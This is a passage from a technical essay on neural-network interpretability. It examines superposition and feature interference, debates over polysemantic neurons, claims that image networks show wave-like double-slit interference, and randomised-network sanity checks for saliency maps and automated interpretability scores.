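| Strengths of A, B and C | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
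| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, ReLU removes both errors and the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two are present at full strength, the network recovers each at half strength. A weak feature can disappear entirely beside a strong one. If all three are present at full strength, their arrows cancel and the network recovers none of them.

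Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present at strength 1 with probability p, independently of the others. Two present features give a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and three give 3. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always output the average value, p, for the third, which gives an average error of p(1 − p).

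| Chance that each feature is present | Error if the network drops one feature | Error with the triangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1/100 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

The two options perform equally well when each feature is active one time in three. As features become rarer than that, the triangle's advantage grows, because it makes errors only when features are active together, and this becomes rare faster than the features themselves do.

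ReLU is essential to this. Without it, the two readings of −0.5 would remain, and the triangle would have a loss of 0.5 every time a single feature appeared. Dropping one feature would give a loss of 1 in a third of those cases and 0 in the rest, for a lower average of 1/3. Elhage and colleagues point to a general proof that a linear version of the model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. In their experiments with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the linear model always kept the five most important features. The ReLU model did the same when features were common, but stored more as they became rarer.

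Features interfere less in spaces with more dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, so one unrelated feature barely disturbs another. But if a hundred are present at once, their random disturbances add up to an error of about 0.3. Even a large network therefore needs most features to be absent most of the time to keep interference low.

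### Real numbers, no wavelength

The cosine is probably what makes the words seem to belong to physics. Two waves with a phase difference of 120° also partly cancel, and the two-slit formula contains the same −0.5. The systems differ in almost everything else:

| | Wave interference | Quantum superposition | Superposition of features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What adds up | Waves, each with an amplitude and a phase | Complex amplitudes for possible outcomes | Arrows made of real numbers |
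| What determines the overlap term | Phase difference, often from a difference in path length | Relative phase of the amplitudes | Dot product of two learned directions |
| Wavelength | Yes | Yes, for a moving particle | None |
| Reading the result | A detector responds to the square of the total | Measurement gives one outcome at random and generally changes the state | Dot products, biases and ReLU give all the readings at once |

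Training selected the 120° angle between the stored directions in the triangle because it reduced the error. In Young's experiment, the overlap term produces the pattern physicists want to explain, but in the toy model the same kind of term is mostly noise that a trained network has to tolerate or remove.

The quantum comparison fails in a different way, because reading the compressed state doesn't collapse it to a single outcome. With A and B both present, that state is one definite arrow pointing opposite to C. Reading A leaves the arrow unchanged, so the network can read B afterwards, or at the same time, and get 0.5 every time. Information is lost because room is short, but this happens before any reading takes place.

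Elhage and colleagues do use physics elsewhere. They call an abrupt switch between ways of storing a feature a "phase change", by analogy with melting and boiling. This is unrelated to the phase of a wave. They also compare the toy model to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere. Reducing interference amounts to spreading out points on a sphere that repel one another in a slightly unusual way, provided that all features are equally important, all stored arrows have length 1, the biases are zero and only one feature is present at a time.

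The researchers defined a feature's dimensionality as the squared length of its arrow, divided by the sum of the squared overlaps of all the arrows with its direction. In the triangle, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so three features share two dimensions equally. When the researchers trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms). The square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted, is a known solution to the Thomson problem for eight points. The match comes from the equations and has nothing to do with waves. The researchers warned that these shapes might be partly peculiar to the toy model.

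### How often features meet

The break-even calculation shows that the angle between two features is only half the story. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, put the other half into the definition. Their "effective interference" between two features is a product of three quantities:

effective interference = overlap × frequency × magnitude

Overlap is the dot product of the two directions. Frequency is how often both features are active on the same input, and magnitude is the average product of their strengths when they are. In the triangle, the overlap is always −0.5. If each feature is present half the time, any two coincide a quarter of the time and their effective interference is −0.125. If each is present one time in twenty, their effective interference is −0.00125, a hundred times smaller, although the geometry is the same. Two features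 that never occur together don't interfere in this sense, even if their directions overlap.

Different pairs of features can also have the same product. With an overlap of 0.2, two features that are both active on 10% of inputs with a magnitude of 0.1 score 0.002, and so do two features that are both active on 0.1% of inputs with a magnitude of 10. Costa and Tolooshams therefore report the three factors as well as their product.

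They call positive values constructive and negative ones destructive. The names fit because the average squared length of the combined arrow equals the sum of the separate contributions plus twice the effective interference of each pair. The intensity formula for two waves has the same form. But the sign does not show whether the interaction helps. If a reconstruction is too long, for instance, a destructive term can bring it closer to the target.

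The definition matters most for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. Costa and Tolooshams analysed a simple design that uses the same directions for reading and writing, fixes their length at 1 and has no bias term. They showed that, under certain assumptions, training pushes apart the directions that are active together, but not all the directions in the list. In experiments on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, constrained designs selectively reduced the overlap among features that occurred together, while constructive contributions remained in freer designs. A researcher who measures only the angles between directions would count many harmless overlaps as interference.

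### Interference in a trained language model

The toy model's designers chose its features, so it can't show that anything similar happens in a network trained on real text. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found a way to look for interference by treating the same matrix, WᵀW, as a set of connections between features. Some connections are useful. Others, called interference weights, exist only because the features share too few dimensions. When Olah and colleagues trained two toy models from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

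*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, identifies such weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text. Transformers are the type of network behind chatbots. This one predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from a vocabulary of 4,096. All its parts communicate through the residual stream, a shared list of 256 numbers that each part reads from and adds to. With only 256 numbers, the directions for 4,096 tokens cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

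One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". Yet its largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other paths through the network reliably outweigh it.

To classify weights, the researchers measured how much each one changed the model's output and how removing it affected the loss. Writing out every connection turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats, lowering that probability by about 10%. Harmful and helpful weights occurred at every size, so discarding small weights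 would not have singled out the interference. The most helpful and effective weights outnumbered the original parameters, so even the cleaned-up model is hard to read.

### One neuron, several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons, and many people now use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably.

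A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, two neurons whose activations can be negative might store two unrelated features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron responds to both features, at 0.6 and 0.8, so it is polysemantic. But there are only two features for two neurons, and their directions are perpendicular, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so there is no superposition or feature interference. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. The residual stream has no activation function of its own to single out particular axes, so it contains no neurons in the usual sense, but it can still hold overlapping features.

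This distinction became important in late 2026, when several groups reported that single neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the classic evidence for superposition was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find that evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also thinks the cat-and-car neuron simply detects a V shape that cat faces and cars have in common.

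Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 without changing the model's size or training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He stresses that the figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

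In a transformer, each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). A neuron that responds to very different texts may therefore be making the same contribution each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Someone who looked only at the inputs would call this neuron polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

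Other work supports part of this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

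A "clean" network can still be complex. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The study measured sparsity and did not test the claim that 90% of poles have one job. Other critics were harsher about the whole programme. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

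These findings make a puzzling neuron weaker evidence of superposition. They also suggest that a network short of room may merge related features, such as different kinds of car. The toy model could hardly have shown this, because its basic experiments used unrelated features. But the arithmetic of the triangle still holds, and so does the evidence from the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer near full capacity probably uses superposition in the residual stream but not among its neurons. The reasons given are that the stream needs it more and that using it everywhere would create too much noise. Readable neurons that write into a crowded residual stream would fit both sets of results.

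A more basic question is whether features are directions at all. In the toy model, doubling a feature's strength only makes it stronger. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each produced one task, but their sum produced an unrelated third. The angle between two directions is therefore not always enough to predict how a network will respond to both. However, artificially added vectors may not resemble the features a model normally uses, so these results don't show that ordinary features behave the same way.

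### The five-part test without waves

Feature interference is a direct claim about a network, so it does not need an analogy to support it. Requiring the source's laws to hold in the target therefore adds little, since the relevant laws are those of dot products and the toy model consists of dot products. An analogy with waves would fail this requirement because nothing in WᵀW acts as a wavelength.

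The toy model easily meets the requirement for measurable terms fixed in advance, because its designers choose the features and anyone can read the directions from W. In a trained language model, the tokens are also known beforehand, but researchers usually have to estimate the other features with a second network. Costa and Tolooshams define effective interference relative to a chosen list of directions, so a different list can give different values.

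The account makes testable predictions. When two features in the triangle are both at full strength, each must read 0.5, and superposition must stop being worthwhile as features become common. A purely linear account predicts that superposition is never worthwhile.

Interventions provide unusually good evidence for the account of interference weights. The account predicts that removing the connection from "IN" to "utions" should improve the model, and measurements of the connection's effect on the loss indicate that it does. So far this evidence comes from a very small language model.

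Which features overlap also depends on the training data. Elhage and colleagues stored five equally common features in two dimensions, and the arrows representing them formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more common, the other arrows moved away from it. When they made that feature rare enough instead, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. The network used superposition in all three cases, so an explanation of what a particular network has learned has to specify which features overlap and by how much. For large models, that list would be very long. Olah and colleagues already work with tens of millions of features and worry that they will need billions, and even ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs.

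## The double-slit patterns reported in an image network

Some claims that neural networks work by wave interference are based on how the networks look inside. *Opening the black box of deep learning* (2018) printed a photograph of real double-slit fringes near a picture of the first layer of a trained convolutional network, and concluded that the network's layers are fringes too. A convolutional network slides the same small sets of weights, called filters, across a whole image. Many first-layer filters are striped because stripes detect lines and edges, which doesn't involve waves. For example, the weights −1, 2 and −1 of the line-detecting neuron would print as a bright stripe between two dark ones.

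Bai, Liu and colleagues (2022) went much further in *Emergence of Double-slit Interference by Representing Visual Space in Artificial Neural Networks* by training networks for the purpose, scoring the patterns they found and repeating the work on several architectures and datasets.

### Locating a skeleton

An object's skeleton is the thin line that runs along the middle of its shape, so a horse's skeleton looks like a stick figure. Bai and colleagues gave their network the skeleton instead of a photograph, which removed colour and texture. They divided the picture into 20 bands and trained the network to predict which band each part of the skeleton lay in. A program can compute these labels from the positions alone, so the researchers call the training self-supervised.

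A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so a filter that responds to a line on the left responds in the same way to that line on the right. The operation itself doesn't mark position, so a network that can name the band must get that information some other way. The researchers suspected that it used a repeating code, and pointed to grid cells, which are brain cells that fire at regularly spaced places.

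Bai and colleagues mainly used FCN8 built on VGG16. VGG16 is an image classifier whose layers shrink the picture as they process it, and FCN8 enlarges the result to label every pixel. A feature map consists of one filter's outputs at all positions. The researchers averaged the feature maps of the last hidden layer over the whole test set, which removes variation between individual skeletons and leaves patterns that depend on position. They identified patterns in the averaged maps as single-slit diffraction and double-slit interference.

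A score called waviness measures the resemblance by detecting peaks and troughs that alternate across the map, with a threshold of 0.1. The main network had a waviness of 0.581 and located skeletons with an accuracy of 0.983. A network with only three layers had a waviness of 0.102 and failed the task, with an accuracy of 0.393.

Bai and colleagues found that the pattern recurs across architectures and datasets and grows during training, which is evidence that it isn't an accident. The three-layer result also fits the idea that the pattern accompanies success at the task, but that network differs from the main one in both depth and success, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

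The waviness score can't distinguish a wave from any other ripple because it doesn't measure the spacing between peaks. Heights of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1 alternate whether or not the peaks are evenly spaced.

### The missing spacing check

The experiment has almost everything needed for a proper test. Some of the labels are symmetric, pairing bands that are equally far from the middle. The 10th and 11th bands are one band-width apart, the 9th and 12th are three apart, and so on up to 19 for the outermost pair. If each pair acts as two slits, there are ten slit separations to compare.

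Two-slit fringes must get narrower as the slits move apart. Nobody knows what the wavelength or the distance to the screen would be in this network, but if both stay the same from pair to pair, the fringe spacing must be inversely proportional to the distance between the slits. If the pair five band-widths apart produces ripples every 30 pixels, the pair 15 band-widths apart must produce them every 10 pixels. The paper's text reports no check of this kind.

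A defender might object that this is the wrong formula, because the slits and the screen in Young's experiment are in different places, while the two bands and the ripples here lie in the same map. Two corks bobbing in step on a pond are perhaps a better comparison. Along the line between them, the spacing of the ripples depends only on the wavelength, however far apart the corks are. This objection seems fair, but it abandons the double-slit analogy. It also implies that all ten pairs should produce the same spacing, so measuring the ripples would have counted against at least one of the two accounts.

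### Other ways to get ripples

Even equal spacing would not show that waves were present, because several ordinary properties of such a network can produce ripples. None of the following explanations has been tested on this network.

Enlarging a map is one possible cause of the patterns. A common method inserts zeros between the values and then smooths over the gaps with a learned filter. A flat row of 3s, for example, becomes 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0. A filter with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5 restores the flat row, but one with weights 0.3, 1 and 0.3 gives 3, 1.8, 3, 1.8. *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (2023) derives the general result that inserting zeros adds high-frequency copies of the signal, which remain as artifacts unless something removes them. These ripples always fall in the same places, so averaging over a test set would preserve them.

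Padding is another. A filter at the edge of a picture needs values from beyond the edge, and the usual choice is zero. Consider a blank row in which every pixel is 1, and apply the weights −1, 2 and −1 three times in succession, leaving out ReLU:

| Stage | Values from the edge inwards |
| --- | --- |
| Blank picture | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After one layer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After two layers | 2, −1, 0, 0, 0 |
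| After three layers | 5, −4, 1, 0, 0 |

A blank image produced a ripple that fades with distance from the edge. ReLU would remove the ripple's negative values, but a network with many filters can preserve them with a second filter whose signs are reversed.

There is good evidence that networks use this edge effect to find position. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze a trained VGG16, the base network Bai and colleagues used, and trained a small add-on to predict horizontal position from its features. The predicted and true positions had a rank correlation of 0.74 on photographs and 0.87 on plain white images. Without VGG16, the add-on scored about 0. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, that zero-padding drives networks to encode position and that a lack of padding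 prevents it.

The kind of padding also matters. In *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024), networks with constant inputs and bias terms in their filters did well only with zero-padding. The other padding methods copy values from the image, so a constant map stays the same at every position.

Padding effects may be more than artifacts. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) traced a group of responses in one network to padding at the edges of its feature maps, and the group vanished when the researchers sampled only the central regions. They still kept the edges in their main analysis because padding is part of how the network normally works. The skeleton network may get its information about position from the edges, which would answer its authors' original question without slits.

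A third possible explanation is that the labels themselves are banded. Because the output identifies one of 20 bands, it has to change from band to band. The last hidden layer feeds that output, so some of its maps would probably rise and fall with the bands. Where two separated bands share a label, a map that helps detect that label may well have two bumps.

Competition between neighbouring classes could then add troughs beside the peaks. Under the usual training loss for classification, the push on each class's score is the target value (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus the predicted probability. Suppose a point lies in band 7, and the network gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to bands 6, 7 and 8. Training pushes the score for band 7 up by 0.5 and the scores for bands 6 and 8 down by 0.2 and 0.3. The scores for distant bands, which the network never confuses with band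 7, hardly move. This can produce a peak with a dip on either side, which looks rather like a diffraction pattern.

These accounts disagree about what sets the spacing of the ripples, so experiments could separate them:

| Source of the ripples | What should set their spacing | A revealing change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-slit interference | The wavelength and the distance between the bands | Compare pairs of bands; wider pairs should give narrower ripples |
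| Enlargement | The factor by which the map grows | Enlarge with a fixed, smooth method |
| Padding | The filters and the distance from the edge | Copy values from the picture instead of adding zeros |
| Banded labels | The width of a band | Train with 10 bands instead of 20 |
| Competition between classes | The width of a band | Train each class separately, so that none competes |

### Stripes as an attack

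Bai and colleagues also tested whether waves matter to vision networks by adding striped noise to pictures. The most harmful stripes lowered the score of a segmentation network, which labels the regions of a picture, from 0.765 to 0.501, and an object detector's score from 0.453 to 0.150. The gentlest stripes raised the segmentation score slightly, to 0.799. This test is the closest the paper comes to an intervention.

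However, an earlier study gives a reason to expect them in almost any convolutional network. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, started from the fact that when a filter slides over a regular wave of stripes, and the picture wraps around at the edges, the output is a wave with the same spacing, though its strength and position may change. In a stack of such layers without activation functions, the input change with the largest effect can therefore be a single wave of stripes. The proof doesn't cover real networks with ReLU, so they tested those experimentally.

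On ImageNet photographs, random noise changed four classifiers' answers for 8–12% of pictures, while a single wave of stripes with the same maximum strength changed them for 35–50%. A fully connected network, which doesn't slide filters across the image, mostly lacked this weakness. Krishnamachari (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset and training method as well as its architecture.

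Sensitivity to stripes is thus poor evidence that a network represents space with waves. Bai and colleagues saw no wave pattern in networks trained on ordinary vision tasks, which include segmentation and detection, yet the stripes impaired networks of this kind. The wave code could still be present but hidden under information about objects, though this would need to be shown.

### How the claim fares

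The claim falls short of the five-part test from the start because it identifies no wavelength, phase or path difference in the network. The two bands could correspond to the slits, but nothing corresponds to the light. Without those quantities, we can't check whether they obey the laws of interference. The resemblance also yields no numerical prediction that the rival accounts don't share. The test's intervention requirement is to change a phase inside the network and predict the resulting change in the output. The striped noise doesn't meet this requirement because it changes the input and does harm.

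The claim holds up better when we ask what would differ under other training. The pattern appeared in networks trained to locate things but not in those trained on ordinary tasks, so it is related in some way to what the networks learned. But this would be equally true if the pattern came from the banded labels. According to the abstract, the discoveries reveal how convolutional networks encode visual space "to a certain extent". Even this is more than the evidence supports, though the pattern is a real regularity that deserves an explanation.

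A follow-up paper tried to supply the missing quantities. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Mode-locking Theory for Long-Range Interaction in Artificial Neural Networks*, borrowed an idea from lasers, in which waves with fixed wavelengths and phases add up to sharp pulses. They considered waves that fit between two sides of an object a distance L apart, with wavelengths of 2L/3, 2L/5, 2L/7 and so on, and chose the phases so that all the waves peak halfway between the sides. If u is the distance from that midpoint, the average of the first three is

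⅓ × [cos(3πu/L) + cos(5πu/L) + cos(7πu/L)]

This equals 1 at the midpoint, falls to about −0.54 L/5 away, and returns to 0 at both sides. The sum is a sharp peak with a trough on each side, which could in principle mark the middle of an object.

The theory clearly improves on the double-slit analogy because it specifies wavelengths and phases. But the experiments again tested for the final shape, not for the waves that are supposed to compose it. The networks were trained to find the axis of symmetry of randomly generated rectangles, and the paper reports the pattern in every configuration tested, from the weakest (an F-measure, or combined accuracy score, of 0.455) to the strongest (0.869). Any network that marks a thin line and suppresses its surroundings would show a peak between two troughs.

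They also report that convolutional skeleton detectors for real scenes don't show the pattern, while their own transformer-based detector does. They suggest this is because convolutional networks are weak at linking distant parts of an image and natural scenes are too complicated. Yet ProMask, one of the convolutional detectors, scored 0.564 to the transformer's 0.568 on one dataset, and 0.858 to its 0.900 on another, so a network can apparently find skeletons nearly as well without the pattern. *ElasticDino* (2026) reports that the feature maps of vision transformers also contain artifacts tied to position, most prominent where the picture has a nearly constant colour.

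The word "interference" can also describe image networks without referring to fringes. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, studies how a classifier combines its channels, each the output of one filter. Shu reconstructs an image from each channel and splits it into scene content shared by all channels and a remainder particular to that channel. The classifier weights some channels positively and others negatively. If one channel shows a bird against trees and another shows mostly the trees, subtracting the second from the first leaves the bird.

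Shu found that the positive and negative parts each contained both foreground and background, while their sum was concentrated on the foreground. Shu also removed channels to connect this structure to the network's predictions. "Destructive interference" here means subtraction and involves no wavelength. One can read the weights that perform it directly from the network.

### Waves derived from a circuit

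Models of the visual cortex offer an example of a stronger claim about interference. In *Interference of Neural Waves in Distributed Inhibition-stabilized Networks*, Savel'ev and Gepshtein (2018) began with a standard neuroscience circuit of one excitatory cell, which raises the activity of the cells it connects to, and one inhibitory cell, which lowers it. They connected many copies of this circuit in a chain, then wrote down and solved the equations for the firing rates.

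When a small stimulus excites a single point in the chain, activity spreads through the connections. For suitable connection strengths, it settles into a wave along the chain that gets weaker with distance. The connection strengths combine into a number T that determines the wavelength. When T lies between −1 and 1 and the wave fades slowly,

wavelength ≈ 360°/arccos(−T)

measured in copies of the circuit. If T is −0.5, arccos(0.5) is 60° and the wavelength is six copies. If T is 0, it is four. If T is above 1 or below −1, activity simply dies away and there is no such wave. The model therefore specifies when the analogy fails, which a resemblance between pictures can't do.

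For two weak stimuli, the response at each point is the sum of the two waves. *Spatially distributed computation in cortical circuits* (Gepshtein, Pawar and colleagues, 2022) describes how the waves reinforce each other when the stimuli are one wavelength apart and cancel when they are half a wavelength apart. The spacing of the ripples stays the same as the stimuli move apart because the connections determine it. This is closer to the corks on a pond than to the double slit, and the paper doesn't call it a double slit.

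The earlier paper proposed testing such predictions by measuring how easily people see a faint mark between two strong stimuli. Gepshtein and colleagues ran a version of this test with two people, who looked for a faint line between two striped patches. Sensitivity to the line rose and fell with distance from the patches. The model predicts that the period of this variation does not depend on how finely striped the patches are, and the measurements showed no systematic dependence.

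Gepshtein and colleagues also analysed recordings from 74 neurons in one macaque and 66 in another, made in a cortical area that responds to motion. The model predicted that the flicker rate these neurons prefer would depend on the spacing of the stripes, rising over one part of the range and falling over another. They report that this effect was previously unknown and that they found it in both animals.

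The evidence comes from only two people and two monkeys, and the model has many adjustable strengths. Nobody altered the connections in a living cortex to see whether the wavelength changed as the formula requires, so the intervention condition remains unmet. The authors conclude only that interfering waves account for cortical computation "at least in part". But here the wave is a solution of the circuit's equations, its wavelength follows from named connections, and the predictions could have failed. The circuit's cells excite and inhibit one another continuously, whereas an image classifier passes signals forward once, so these results don't show that a classifier also computes with interfering waves.

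### Training a network to interfere

Trained networks don't obviously work by interference, but one could build a network that does. In *Dynamics of feed forward induced interference training*, Tang (2020) proposed training a network by adjusting when signals arrive. Each small patch of a picture sends signals towards several targets, one for each class, and the signals can take routes of different durations. Training uses a local rule instead of gradient descent to change the probability of each route. The aim is for signals that match a target to reach it at the same moment and reinforce one another. The network then chooses the class whose target receives the strongest burst.

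Tang tested the method on four handwritten digits, 0, 1, 2 and 4. After one pass through five examples of each digit in mixed order, the network classified 86.7% of test images correctly, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary one-layer network trained by gradient descent. After ten passes, the scores were 83.8% and 80.0%, and Tang notes that the ordinary network can reach 94% or higher with more data and training. The method's advantage is therefore in learning from very few examples.

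It is less clear that interference produces this advantage. The signals in the digit task have no wavelength and don't change as they travel, so "constructive interference" means that similar signals arrive together. Tang also acknowledges a mismatch between the goal and the updating rule, which rewarded matching signals at any time and was not designed to concentrate them into one burst. A network that learned which patches of the picture count towards which digit might do as well.

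Tang's second experiment uses phases in the full sense. Two sources send out arrows that rotate at the same rate, either in step or half a turn apart, and the network has to identify which. It was correct 97% of the time. As with light, whether two arrows add or cancel on arrival depends on their starting angles and travel times. Tang built the phase into the signals, so nobody has to look for it in the trained network.

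## Why a matching pattern does not show a mechanism

The ripples in the skeleton-finding network could come from two-slit interference, but they could also come from padding, enlargement or banded labels. Any pattern in a network can likewise have several possible sources, so a match supports one of them only to the extent that the others would have been unlikely to produce the pattern.

### What a match is worth

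Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. One takes the odds on a hypothesis before seeing the pattern and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the pattern if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the pattern if it is false

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a network works by interference (all figures here are invented). Ripples would appear in the network's feature maps 90% of the time if this is right, and 60% of the time if it is wrong, because ordinary causes such as padding also produce them. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so finding ripples moves the odds to 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6. A match that looks very good has therefore raised the probability only from 10% to about 14%.

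Now suppose the researcher also measures the spacing of the ripples, and it changes with the distance between the bands as the fringe formula requires. Interference would give this result, say, 90% of the time, and ordinary causes 5%. The ratio of 18 raises the odds of interference from 1:6 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Both observations were equally likely under interference, so the second is stronger evidence only because the alternatives would rarely have produced it.

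The more quantities a researcher checks for a match, the more likely an accidental one becomes. If each of 40 independent quantities has a 5% chance of resembling a wave by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A single match from such a search is therefore almost no evidence of a shared mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration that a matching pattern does not show a mechanism. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

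A dead salmon is a good control for a brain-imaging analysis because it has no brain activity to detect. Researchers can make a similar control for a neural network by replacing its trained weights with random ones. If the same analysis finds the same pattern in the random network, training isn't needed to produce it.

### Pictures that survive a scrambled network

An early use of this control was to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for the chosen class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a variant, discards negative values while working backwards through the network. Its maps look cleaner and outline the object crisply.

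In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output down to the input, and redrew its saliency maps at each stage. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when nothing the network had learned was left.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. The networks memorised these labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, which would have looked like a sensible explanation to anyone who didn't know about the shuffling.

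An edge detector, a standard tool that outlines objects without using any network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues explained how a network can act like one with a model of a single convolutional layer. Take a filter with arbitrary weights 3, −1 and −1, slide it along a row of pixels, apply ReLU and add up the results. Where the brightness is even, every unit is active and the gradient for each pixel is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Where the brightness jumps from 1 to 5, the two units at the jump have totals of −3 and −7, so they switch off. The gradients along the row are then

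1, 1, −2, −1, 3, 2, 1, 1

The map is flat except around the edge, although nobody trained these weights to find edges.

For other methods, the answer depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the picture fades in from black, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps, which unlike visual inspection takes account of whether values are positive or negative, fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

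Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticized the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture, so a good map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps can therefore agree even if the saliency method works correctly.

To separate these possibilities, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map would differ between a trained network and a random one. In one task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the revised test.

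Passing a randomisation test is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that maps made of random noise easily get high scores, because noise always changes. A method can also score well because its maps change, even when the randomisation has hardly affected the network's output. The replies weaken the case against guided backpropagation somewhat, but they don't justify judging a map by how convincing it looks. Yona and Greenfeld could tell which maps were right only because they had built the tasks themselves.

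### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often score the directions that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations by whether another language model can describe what each one responds to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores depend on the original model having learned anything.

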